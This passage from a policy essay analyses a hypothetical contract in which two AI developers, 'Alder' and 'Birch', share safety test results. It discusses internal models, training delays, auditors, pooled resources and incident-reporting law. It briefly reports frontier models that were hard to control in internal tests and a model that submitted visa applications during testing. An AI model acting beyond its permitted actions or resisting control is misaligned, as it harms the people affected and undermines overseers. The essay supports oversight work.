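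The draft would be harder to apply to unreleased models. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A contract that required review only before release would never cover a model kept internal, so the draft also covers models used widely inside a company. "Widely" is vague, though, and a limit on the number of employees with access would be easier to check.

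These are also the models a developer would least want a rival to see. Birch's reviewers might learn what Alder could do months before anyone else did. Alder would be tempted to delay the review by calling the model an experiment, and Birch would be tempted to use what its reviewers learned.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a developer's three-month lead.

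The draft would not have required this delay or made a rival match it, but it could have helped a rival understand the reason for it. Birch might otherwise suspect that Alder was short of chips and was presenting the shortage as caution. If Alder's test results showed a real problem, Birch would have better evidence that Alder was delaying out of caution, and might decide to be more careful itself. But Birch could also use the six weeks to catch up, and the contract would give Alder no remedy.

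The last event is OpenAI's dismissal in October of three safety researchers, the kind of people who would have to make such a contract work. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute this. One said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

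Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right, but the dispute shows that an employee can consider a conversation ordinary work while the employer considers it a breach. Under the draft, safety staff would talk to a direct competitor, which is even more sensitive. An engineer who feared dismissal would send only what the list required, and Birch might mistake that caution for concealment.

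The draft therefore needs another term that states what reviewers may disclose, to whom and through which channel, and forbids either developer to punish staff who follow those rules. An arbitrator could check whether a message followed the rules, but it would be harder to prove why someone lost their job, especially if the employer gave a different reason.

### Changes that would strengthen the draft

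#### Outside reviewers

In the calculation above, the penalty needed to deter Alder depends heavily on the chance of discovery. If an outside reviewer raised that chance from 20 to 80 percent, the necessary penalty would fall from 74 to about 18.

The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Alder and Birch could have their auditors check each quarterly report against the test logs. Each auditor would tell the other developer only whether the report was complete, without having to reveal commercial details.

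An auditor who depends on Alder for future work may be reluctant to accuse it of hiding something. The developers could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor together and agreeing that neither could dismiss the auditor alone. The auditor would also need enough access to find what Alder had left out. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could notice a test that was missing from the official log.

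#### Something valuable to lose

The developers could also create a shared resource that neither wants to lose. Felstead suggests pooling computing power for safety work or building models together for safety evaluation. If access to the resource were worth another 5 per quarter, the partnership would be worth 6. With d at 0.5 and K at 0, the largest gain from cheating that Alder could be trusted to refuse would rise from 1 to 6.

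The resource has to be something a departing developer cannot take with it. Alder could copy a set of tests before it cheated and keep using them, but it could not copy next month's computing time or tests that a joint team had not yet written. A pact among all the leading developers could pay for a more valuable resource, but more rivals would see each report. Gilson, Sabel and Scott argue in *Contract and Innovation* that the right form of contract depends partly on how many firms face similar circumstances.

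A government could provide the reward instead. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. If certification required an agreement like the draft, a developer caught hiding results could lose that protection, which might be worth far more than its partner's reports.

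This would strengthen the contract by weakening liability, which gives the developers a reason to consider harm to outsiders. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Ball's proposal would protect developers from liability only for misuse by customers, but that misuse could include some of the worst cases. The public would have to trust that certification prevented more harm than the lost liability would have.

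#### A legal duty behind the contract

A law could require developers to report serious incidents to a government whether or not they had a contract with each other. Alder would then still have to report incidents if it left the partnership, and so would developers that never joined.

The United States took a step in this direction in October 2026, when the White House's AI task force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. A statute with fines would give developers a stronger reason to comply than an instruction from a task force.

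The European Union's AI Act already requires incident reporting, but the requirement has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that an incident with no physical damage might not count as serious under the Act's definition. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for AI models, reads the term more broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its physical infrastructure. A contract could fill the remaining gaps by covering near misses, since developers learn a lot from them even when no one is harmed.

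A legal duty is also the best way to keep developers from leaving when it suits them, because it removes some of the advantage of leaving. Anthropic's choices suggest that this advantage matters. It has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, while *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may have other causes, but a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has good reason to choose a shorter wait than it would accept if they had to wait too.
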